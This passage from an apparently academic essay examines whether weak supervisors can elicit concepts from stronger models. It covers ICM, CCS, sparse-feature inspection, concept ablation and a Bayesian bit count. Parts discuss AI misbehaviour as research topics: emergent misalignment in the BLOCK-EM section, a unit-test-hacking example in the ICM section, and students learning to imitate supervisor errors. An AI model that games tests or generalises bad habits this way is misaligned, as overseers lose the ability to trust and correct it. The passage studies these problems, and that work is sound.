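That leaves generative finetuning as the best example of an intervention that improves weak-to-strong training without naming the concept, and its success depends on somebody choosing suitable text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports a similar dependence for an extra stage of training between general pretraining and finetuning. Models that had this stage needed smaller internal changes during later finetuning, which is one sign of a salient concept, but the stage improved performance when its data closely matched the target task. The theory in Yao and colleagues also requires the dominant pattern in the pretraining data to align well enough with the concept the weak labels are about. In their simulations, students outperformed the supervisor only when this alignment passed a threshold.

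A designer who picks the text for its relevance is helping to meet that condition, which is a form of specification, though a much looser one than naming the concept. Training on chat replies could make helpfulness more salient, but also politeness, length, fluency and anything else that helps to predict a reply. Unlike the word "helpful", the text doesn't single out one of these, so the selection depends on the weak labels.

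How well this approach avoids naming the concept depends on where the text comes from. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* generated training documents from a short description of the fact, rule or motivation the model was meant to learn. The student only predicts text at this stage and sees no labels, but the documents state the concept outright, so a gain from them would not support the reply. Collecting existing conversations and hiding the ratings is a better test of the reply.

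A weaker form of the objection's premise therefore still holds. A designer needs to know roughly where the concept matters, even if they can't name it or recognise good instances of it. This is easy for chat preferences, since someone who can't say which of two replies is better can still collect replies. It is harder for a concept the designer lacks altogether, because they can't tell which text is relevant. The off-topic replies in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggest that text chosen only for its general form might still help such a designer somewhat, but the weak labels alone would have to identify the concept.

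## The reply that naming a concept is easier than labelling its instances

Another way to reply is to concede more to the objection. On this reply, the designer picks out the intended concept, usually by naming it, and so must already have it in some sense, but does not supply the student's accuracy, because a person can name a concept without being able to tell which things fall under it. Naming or roughly describing a concept without saying which things fall under it is a coarse specification.

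### Referring to a concept without recognising its instances

In a well-known example from 1970s philosophy of language, some people cannot tell an elm from a beech and think of each as just "a common deciduous tree". They are still talking about elms when they use the word "elm". Their ideas of the two trees are the same, so nothing in their heads explains this. The word refers to elms because other people can tell the trees apart, and everyone else relies on them. Similarly, many people buy and wear gold, but only a few can test for it.

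Experts can identify elms, but people supervising a system more capable than themselves may have no experts to rely on. In a companion example, set in 1750, nobody could have distinguished water from a liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical make-up. According to the argument, the word "water" still referred to H2O, because speakers meant whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their lakes and left it to later investigators to find out what made it the same. A designer's phrase "secure code" might likewise refer to something definite before anyone can check every program.

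These examples are about what the designer's word refers to. The reply also requires that the model have a matching concept and that the designer's instruction select it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this is possible. Networks trained only to predict their data often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, although nobody taught them the category. Wentworth therefore thinks the hard part is pointing to a concept, not learning it.

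Wentworth then imagines training such a network on crude data about what people want. Like weak labels, the data fit both the intended concept and the process that produced them. If the network already has a simple representation of the concept but would have to learn to model the process from scratch, it may use the concept. This requires data good enough to indicate the concept but too noisy for the network to learn the process. Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meet both conditions. He gives this approach a 10–20% chance of success, even assuming that the network has a simple representation of human values. The OpenAI students whose true accuracy rose and then fell during training are consistent with his account, since they seem to have first used a concept they already had and then started to learn the supervisor's errors.

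Wentworth's pointer is a set of labels. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* suggested using words instead. They argued that a model that has learned from human language will have some concept for any phrase people use, so one could say the phrase and see what it activates. The commenter did not expect this to work for "human values", a phrase people use in contradictory ways. Another commenter objected that an existing concept reduces the labelled data needed, but not to zero.

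### Internal Coherence Maximization

Five years later, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested an algorithm that keeps the phrase but starts without labels. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) takes a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled examples, and searches for the labels that fit together best according to the model. The researchers then finetune the same model on these labels or put them in its prompt as solved examples. This is a useful test of the reply because there is no weak supervisor, so the wording of the task has to specify the concept without help from weak labels.

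The researchers first write each example as a claim. In maths, the model sees a problem, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", which it completes with True or False. For a pair of chatbot replies, the claim is that "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B".

A scoring function then rates any proposed set of labels. Its main part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others:

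P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

D is the set of labelled examples, xᵢ is one example and yᵢ is its proposed label. To calculate each term, the researchers put the other examples and their labels in the prompt and read off the probability the model gives yᵢ. With four examples, P(D) is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.42, if the model gives every label a probability of 0.9. If it does no better than chance and gives each label 0.5, P(D) is about −2.77. Labels that follow a rule familiar to the model therefore score well.

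So do some useless labels. If every label is True, the model can easily predict the next one. The second part of the score, I(D), penalises this by counting logical contradictions between labels. Two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right, and reply A cannot be better than reply B while B is better than A. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

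They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks that code works, and hacking them means making them pass without solving the problem. There are 16 ways to label the four statements. The consistency rule requires different labels within the first pair and within the last pair, which leaves four ways. Mutual predictability favours the two in which statements 2 and 4 have the same label, because honesty and correct code go together. These two are exact reverses of each other. The model selects False, True, False, True because it has learned what "harmless" means. If a made-up word replaced "harmless", the reversed labels would describe an equally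 simple rule.

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long for a real dataset, so ICM uses an approximate search:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the higher score.
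4. It accepts the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, which helps it to escape from poor solutions. The chance of this is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.

The search usually took two to four steps per example. In one test the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, and final accuracy dropped only moderately. If the model had just continued the pattern it was given, its final labels would have been reversed. Its understanding of the task must have outweighed the first few labels.

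The people running ICM supply:

- the examples, including the candidate answers or replies to judge
- the sentence that names the concept
- the consistency rule, and the information about which examples it connects
- the settings of the search, such as α and the number of random labels at the start.

The supervisor is not meant to supply the correct label for any example. The researchers' forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* states that ICM still needs human input, such as a task description or written principles, because the algorithm on its own gives people little control over how the resulting model behaves.

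### How ICM compares with training on correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three standard tasks, using Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the others. They also finetuned copies of the models on ground-truth labels (ordinary human labels for the preference task) and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model trained extensively on human feedback.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | GPT-4o labels |
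|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) | 75.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |

Before this training, the Llama models scored about 48%, 60% and 50% on the three tasks, even with a carefully designed prompt. This suggests that naming the concept in a prompt achieves very little without the search, though a stray space at the end of the prompts in the researchers' code may have lowered the scores. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the following word, so a prompt that ends in one is unusual input and tends to make them produce numbers. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues removed the space. Untrained models then did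 slightly better, and they improved more when the prompt also contained examples with random labels.

The Alpaca result is less impressive than it looks because each human training label came from one annotator, while the correct answers used for scoring came from a majority vote among four. A model can beat a single annotator's labels by being more consistent, without understanding helpfulness better than people do. The result still partly supports the reply, because a sentence containing the words "helpful and harmless" was more useful than about 2,000 individual judgements of which response was better.

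The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem, because ground-truth labels leaked into the consistency rule. In the paper, the rule is that two different answers cannot both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used was that two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their ground-truth labels matched, and opposite labels if they did not. Their example is a question about the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. The candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all false. If a model labels Rome false because it is a capital, the rule forces it to label Saint Petersburg false too, even if its prediction for Saint Petersburg was uncertain. The four answers also contradict each other, so it is implausible that the label they share is "true".

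A question with four candidate answers has 16 possible labellings, and this rule leaves only two. The experimenters had supplied most of the information about the right answers while appearing to supply none, which is the problem raised in the objection. But that information probably explains only part of the score. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule on TruthfulQA, results were only moderately worse. The maths and preference rules did not use ground truth in this way.

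The close match with ground-truth labels also depends on how much training data is used. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task. Shrivastava and colleagues used around 30,000 for maths and chat preferences, which raised the accuracy of models trained on correct labels by about 10 points. They did not run ICM itself at that size, but simpler unsupervised methods related to it improved much less or not at all, and some fell to near chance. They suggest that a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which elicitation cannot do.

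The standard tasks may also make the method look better than it is. Canavan and colleagues point out that these tasks often contain no concept more salient to the model than truth. They found the same pattern with news comments as with political claims, and the methods they tested on the comments included a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. The methods did well when the prompt asked about toxicity, the most salient quality, and badly when it asked about another quality. The designer's word had a clear meaning in these tests, but it did not determine which concept the model picked up. The reply is therefore safe only where no other concept in the data is more salient to the model than the named one.

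### A reward model from one sentence

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning and so determines what the assistant learns to do. They collected 5,000 pairs of outputs and described the task in one sentence, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the pairs and became the reward model. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on production-quality human labels.

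The examples were too long to fit many in one prompt, so the researchers used a different form of ICM. They split the data into parts, finetuned the model on all but one, and used it to relabel the one left out. They repeated this for every part, resolving contradictions along the way in favor of the model's most confident answer.

Each reward model was then used to train an assistant. A third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants about equally good on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

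On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the ICM reward model beat a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to the one trained on 5,000. On two of the hardest parts of the test, which cover difficult chat and maths questions, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than 5,000 human labels. In these experiments, the advantage of naming over labelling therefore did not grow with the model's ability. Good human labels contained information about the hard cases that the one-sentence description did not elicit from the stronger model.

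### Guessing an author's gender

People can judge maths solutions and chatbot replies fairly well, so on those tasks naming the concept mostly saves them work. The reply needs a task that people can describe but not perform, and Wen and colleagues provide one. They paired blog posts by men with blog posts by women, using a research collection whose writers had reported their own gender. The task was to decide which post in each pair was more likely to be by the man. The consistency rule was the same as for chatbot replies.

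Five native English speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing tried the task. They were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A Llama model reached 79.7% with ICM labels and 80.5% with ground-truth labels. With 100 pairs, the human test figure could easily be off by 10 points in either direction, but that is not enough to close the gap with the model.

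Most of the objection's premises hold here. The designer who wrote the task description knew what it means for a man to have written a post, and without that description nothing would have led the model to sort posts by the author's gender instead of age or subject. But people who understand the question still answer it with only about 60% accuracy. The model's other 20 points cannot come from the designer's ability to apply the concept, because people cannot apply it that accurately. They must come from regularities the model learned from a vast number of texts. People wrote those texts, but no individual had extracted the regularities and given them to the model.

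But the annotators had little chance to prepare. Someone who studied thousands of posts with known authors might do much better, and a statistician could build a classifier from those posts. The experiment shows that a designer who names a concept can get more accurate labels than people can give when they name it, but not that the model exceeded what people could achieve with unlimited effort.

A later re-run by Shrivastava and colleagues changed the explanation of the result. The untrained Llama model scored about 75% when simply asked the question, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Putting many correctly labelled examples in the prompt raised the score to about 78%, compared with 80% in the original paper. The researchers are not sure why their numbers differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason.

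The re-run leaves only about three points for ICM or any other method to add, so most of the gain can no longer be credited to the algorithm. But it strengthens the case for naming, because the question alone, with no search, consistency rule or labels, beat the annotators by about 15 points. A critic who suspects that the algorithm's design leaked information about the answers has to explain how one sentence that applies equally to every pair could have leaked it.

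The ICM result is less secure. Shrivastava and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, tried to reproduce the gender and Alpaca runs with the published code. On gender, label accuracy rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. On Alpaca, it reached about 75% but fell to about 46%, worse than chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The original team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would again require correct labels. On gender, simpler methods matched prompting with ground-truth labels, so the wider finding holds even if ICM is unreliable.

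Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei also got ICM to work, applying it to moral judgements with four openly available models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). They wrote a short claim for each kind of judgement, such as "This Statement is a reasonable justification". On a collection of everyday moral claims, every model's labels were at least 81% accurate. The gains varied widely between concepts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday right and wrong, but only from 52% to 60% on deciding which of two experiences was more pleasant. Since the correct answers were themselves people's judgements, the study adds evidence that a short description can bring out a concept, but not that the model can apply it better than people.

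### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who privately prefers poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, made sure that only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and its accuracy was no higher than chance.

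*Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues' summary of the paper, describes this as a limit on what ICM can elicit, because the concept must be salient to the model. But the model surely has the concept of a poem that mentions the sun. It failed because the word "better" does not identify that concept. If the researchers had asked which poem mentions the sun, the model would presumably have answered almost perfectly.

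With that fix, the objection would be right. Anyone who knows that the rule is "mentions the sun" can apply it to every poem by looking for one word, so the model's accuracy would reflect only what the designer already knew. In the gender task, the description also identifies the concept, but it does little to help a person label a particular post. How much the designer contributes therefore depends on how much harder the concept is to apply than to state. The difference is almost zero for the sun poems, while for the blog posts it was worth 15 to 20 points of accuracy.

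Many preferences fall between these cases because a rough description of the person can indicate them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to infer how people with a given nationality or political affiliation would answer survey questions. The designer names the group but does not need to know its answers. This can work because the model has learned from what people in that group wrote about their views. No such writing exists for one person's unexplained taste in poems, so that person would have to describe the taste or label some poems. Even unreliable labels would give a student evidence that the word "better" does not.

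## The reply that the supervisor can choose among concepts the model already has

A third reply to the circularity objection is that the supervisor only needs to recognise the concept among candidates drawn from the model, not specify it beforehand. The person with a private taste for poems about the sun, for example, may be unable to explain what they like. But they might recognise it if a researcher showed them a list of the qualities that a model picks up most strongly in poems, and the list included mentioning the sun.

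A supervisor could need very little information to pick out a concept the student already has. Choosing one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, which is three bits for eight candidates and ten for 1,024, whereas labelling 1,000 examples can take 1,000 bits. If the list of candidates is short and includes the right concept, almost all the information in the student's answers must have come from the student.

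### Why the list might be short

Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that a search for the concept of truth inside a model would produce only a short list of candidates. Keeping track of whether text is true helps a model predict it, because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Models often represent useful features like this simply, as directions in their activations. If a statement is true, its negation is also false, and Burns thought few other features would share this logical structure.

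Researchers could therefore search a model for every feature with this structure by finding one, then looking for another that was uncorrelated with it, and so on. Burns expected a capable model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would think it true, but not whether Bill Gates would think it true, unless the prompt mentioned him. He usually imagined that choosing among the features would take one to three bits of information, and thought that even ten would make little difference.

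### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested part of this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which starts with yes-or-no questions and no answers.

1. The researchers write out each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
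2. They run both versions through a pretrained model and record the activations. The model itself does not change.
3. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the clearest difference between the two versions would be the last word.
4. They train a linear probe that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true.

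If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p₋ the probability for the "No" version, the probe's loss on that question is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Training makes the loss as small as possible. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower probability towards zero. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. The probe's final answer is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋.

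The loss is zero if the probe gives every true version 1 and every false version 0, or the reverse. Someone must therefore decide which end of the direction means "true", which takes one bit. Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever choice scored better on the test questions, so correct answers supplied that bit and CCS could never score below 50%. They describe a way to settle the direction without labels but did not use it in these tests. Weak labels could probably settle it too, as they do in Wen and colleagues' method for chat preferences.

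CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment to balance their answers, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe without using a label for any individual question. It sometimes did well with a single pair of statements, which Burns, Ye and colleagues take as a sign that truth is salient in these models.

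Another of their results makes it doubtful that the logical structure of truth was responsible. They took the difference between the activations for the two versions of each question and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This method doesn't use the rule about negation, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy. Most of that accuracy may come from writing each question in two versions that differ mainly in truth.

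### Why the rule does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can assign probability 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the lower one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The probe's final answers then depend only on whether the question has that property.

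The same argument works for any set of answers. 1,000 questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers, and each satisfies the rule perfectly. The rule connects only the two versions of each question, so it leaves all 1,000 answers open. A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives an arbitrary set of answers with the same loss, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected.

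The theorems show that something other than the loss must determine which feature CCS finds, but not that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could express it. The 2024 paper *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains that CCS removes the most salient difference between the two versions and assumes that the next most salient one is knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption by using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two standard methods for finding groups in data sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results across runs that differed only in the probe's random starting values, but in a substantial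 number of runs it sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

A commenter questioned how CCS could have learned this. Both versions of a prompt end in the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability, which the loss penalises. One of the researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of two features. It gives a higher probability to the version that labels the review positive on banana prompts, and to the version that labels it negative on shed prompts. Each pair is then consistent, and the final answer depends only on the added word.

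A linear probe can do this only if the model represents the combination along a separate direction. The commenter had never noticed this in similar data and would have been shocked if models generally did it. The researcher said that unpublished plots supported the explanation, but did not claim that it would always hold. CCS missed the sentiment of the reviews whichever of them is right, but we should worry more about other data if models often represent such combinations, because many incidental differences between questions could then distract CCS.

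The experiment is less damaging to the third reply than to CCS. Plots of the activations showed the prompts grouped by the added word and, less prominently, by the sentiment of the review. Probes trained on correct labels also still worked well. The right concept was therefore still available, but a method that returns only the most prominent feature missed it. A supervisor who saw both candidates could easily have rejected the one that tracked the added word.

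### How many candidates there are

A distractor that resembles the truth is more worrying. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to each film review saying that a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

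These results fit the view that a model represents what various people believe, and that those beliefs can be mistaken for the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules would not necessarily exclude them.

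One reader of Burns's argument thought the number could be astronomical. Suppose a model represents each fact along its own direction, with its negation pointing the opposite way. A probe can then treat any mixture of facts and falsehoods as "true" and still obey the rule. With 300 facts there are 2³⁰⁰ mixtures, and choosing one takes 300 bits, as many as labelling every fact. The reader doubted that models work exactly like this but expected something similar with groups of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. Another reader objected that a network has too few parameters to have exponentially many features. But the mixtures only need to be directions that a probe could find, so the network doesn't have to store each one separately.

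There is little direct evidence that the model has a long list of concepts to choose from. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes that seemed to find Alice's stated opinion may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. They also tried to get CCS to find the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of the researchers still gave their original hypothesis a 90–95% probability, though they were less confident than before the experiment.

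The researchers were also more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help implement an alignment strategy. They were 70% confident of the same for the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency, which leaves considerable room for a better method. These numbers are informed guesses from a poll of five of the six authors, who had spent a long time trying to make CCS work.

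### Choosing by inspection

CCS tries to find the right feature automatically. Another approach is to show people the features a model uses and let them remove the wrong ones, which makes the intended concept more salient than the alternatives. These features come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most.

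*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tested this on short biographies of professors and nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fitted gender as well as profession, and more labels of the same kind could not have separated the two. The researchers were interested in such cases partly because a human overseer's approval could be ambiguous in the same way.

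They trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small language model and identified 67 features that explained its decisions. They then inspected each feature and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to a person's profession. After that, they could optionally retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

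| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ambiguous data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data with correct labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The inspectors made 67 yes-or-no decisions, at most 67 bits of information, and none was about a particular biography in the dataset. They also chose well. When the researchers instead used correct labels to choose 55 features to remove, accuracy on profession was the same, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

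This is strong evidence that recognising a concept can require less of a supervisor than defining it. The inspectors did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem, or to write down what makes someone a professor, but they did have to recognise that a feature promoting female-associated words had nothing to do with being a nurse. Anyone who can recognise that can also tell a nurse's biography from a professor's, so the experiment does not show people selecting a concept they could not apply themselves.

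It also depended on having a list that people could read. The researchers tried the same procedure with the model's individual neurons, found almost none of them interpretable, and gave up. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that removing features also works in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with a language model checking whether the features are interpretable. Scores with and without this check were strongly correlated (r = 0.81).

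### Removing concepts during training

In the biography experiment, the classifier had already learned to rely on gender before anyone intervened. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted concepts from the model's activations during finetuning, so the model has to learn the task without relying on them. It can be used, for example, to stop a model from learning a gender bias. A person or procedure still has to identify the concepts to remove, and two studies from 2026 automate this step.

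Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, trained models to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would die within 30 days of discharge. Such models can rely on templates and formatting instead of the patient's condition. A language model read the ten passages that most activated each feature and described what the feature stood for. Mu and Chen suppressed a feature only if three separate runs all classified it as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality.

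In one of Mu and Chen's main comparisons, the F1 score, which combines the share of deaths a model predicts with the share of its warnings that are right, rose from 0.260 to 0.296. But each model gives a warning when its risk score passes a cut-off, and when they chose the best cut-off for each model on separate data, the scores were 0.294 and 0.300, so most of the apparent gain disappeared. Another test supports the choice of features more clearly, because removing artefact features improved predictions, while removing the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

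No clinician checked the list, and Mu and Chen warn that some apparent artefacts may contain real clinical information. For example, a template might be used mainly for very sick patients. An inspector who saw only the passages that activated the template's feature could reasonably reject it as formatting, and the model would lose a useful signal.

The other study identifies features by their effects instead of their descriptions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as giving incorrect financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. They compared a model before and after such training to find features that had changed. They kept the 20 that both caused the bad behaviour when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when reversed in the misaligned one, with a language model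 judging the behaviour. When finetuning new models, they penalised shifts of these features in the harmful direction.

Averaged over six subject areas, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The 20 features found with financial advice also worked in the other areas. Nobody had to understand what the features represented, but the method needed a judge that could recognise bad behaviour and a model that was already misaligned.

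With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had come to rely on other directions in the same layer. They searched again and found new features, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. Rejecting the wrong candidates on a list is therefore not always enough, because further training can bring in others.

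### When the right concept looks no better than a wrong one

The number of bits needed to choose a candidate does not show how hard those bits are to obtain. Banana and sentiment are easy to tell apart, as are gender and profession. Suppose instead that the two candidates are "this code is secure" and "an expert reviewer would call this code secure". Choosing between them still takes only one bit, but the same programs would activate both features except where the expert is wrong. In those cases, a supervisor who knows no more than the expert cannot tell which feature is right. This is the problem in the second part of Meno's challenge, how to recognise the right answer on finding it.

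Burns suggested a test that could help to separate the model's beliefs from human ones without the supervisor knowing the answers. On questions about which people have no opinion, a feature for what people would say should stay close to 50%, while a feature for what the model believes should be far from 50%. Farquhar and his co-authors replied that a very capable model may also represent other agents that know as much as it does. Some of these agents might be wrong only about the point in question, and they would be just as confident as the model.

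## How much information a concept's name carries, compared with labels

All three replies assume that the designer supplies much less information than the student uses. Counting bits is one way to check this. If the labels are correct, a name saves surprisingly few labels. But if the labels have systematic errors, they cannot replace a name, and enough of them can undo its effect.

### Prior belief and evidence

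On EleutherAI's reading, weak labels favour the supervisor's habits, while the student's prior favours the truth. For any two hypotheses about what the labels mean, Bayes' rule gives

log odds after training = log odds before training + evidence from the labels

With logarithms to base 2, every term is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. Making the concept salient raises the first term on the right-hand side, and the labels supply the second.

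Some experimental evidence supports this division. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama chat model up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. They also steered the model by pushing its activations towards the same persona. A formula with one term for the strength of the push and another for the number of examples predicted how often the model would answer in character, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out settings. Steering acted like a change in the prior. But the examples were in a prompt, so the result may not apply to finetuning.

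### Picking one concept out of a million

Suppose the labels could be about any of 2²⁰ concepts, roughly a million, and the student considers them all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes 20 bits of information. A name that identifies the concept supplies all 20. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one, so identifying the concept from labels alone takes at least 20 correct labels.

The minimum of 20 labels is an average. A single label can pick out the right concept, as in Donoway and colleagues' example, but when a million concepts are equally likely, the chance of this is one in a million, and no choice of examples brings the average below 20. Even reaching 20 requires every example to split the remaining concepts in half. Real examples seldom do, because most plausible concepts imply the same labels for the easy cases.

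Random errors increase the minimum number of labels needed. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the errors add 0.881 bits of uncertainty to each label, which leaves at most 0.119 bits of information about the concept. The minimum is then 20 / 0.119, or 169 labels.

A name therefore carries as much information as 20 perfect labels or 169 noisy ones, which is little compared with the thousands of labels experimenters often have. The designer's 20 bits cannot contain the student's answers to thousands of new questions.

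Real prompts seem to save more labels than this minimum. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compared two ways of finetuning a language model, one that phrased the task in words and one that added a new output layer. On almost all the tasks, the version with a prompt needed fewer labels to do as well as the other, and the average saving was hundreds of labels. The wording may not account for all of that saving, since the other version also had to learn its output layer from scratch.

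### When the errors follow a pattern

Weak supervisors rarely make their mistakes at random. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are regular enough that the student could learn to predict 99% of its labels. "Tell the truth" then matches 70% of the labels and "imitate the supervisor" matches 99%. If each hypothesis allows for its own rate of mismatches, the average label favours imitation by

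0.881 − 0.081 = 0.80 bits

If a name gives the right concept a 20-bit head start, 25 labels erase it. Doubling the head start to 40 bits only raises that number to 50 labels. A head start that lasted through 10,000 labels would have to be about 8,000 bits, which no name could supply. More labels from the same supervisor now make things worse, whereas with random errors they eventually identify the right concept.

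Students often train on thousands of weak labels, so if they learned like this, weak-to-strong generalization would hardly exist. The calculation leaves out two things.

Real training differs from exact Bayesian updating. It moves the model a limited distance from its pretrained state, and researchers often stop it early. In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of labels, the 20-bit head start would last for 625 labels instead of 25.

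Second, errors that are hard to describe lower the prior on imitation. One standard way of setting priors halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If 300 out of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, it takes about 880 bits to specify which ones. Perfect imitation could gain only roughly that much on those labels, so it has no overall advantage. But if the supervisor prefers longer replies, that habit takes only a few bits to describe, and imitation soon becomes the more probable hypothesis. When Burns and colleagues tested a supervisor that was easy to reproduce, the students agreed with it on new questions much more often than it was right.

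How long a name's effect lasts therefore depends heavily on the supervisor's errors. Only the difference between the two priors matters, so making the supervisor's habit less salient should help as much as making the truth more salient. The inspectors in the biography experiment made the habit less salient by removing features related to gender.

A similar trade-off appears in theory that does not assume Bayesian updating. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a student's improvement over its supervisor cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. Training on weak labels reduces that disagreement, so the more closely the student matches the labels, the less room it has to improve on its supervisor.

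### Names that may pick out the wrong concept

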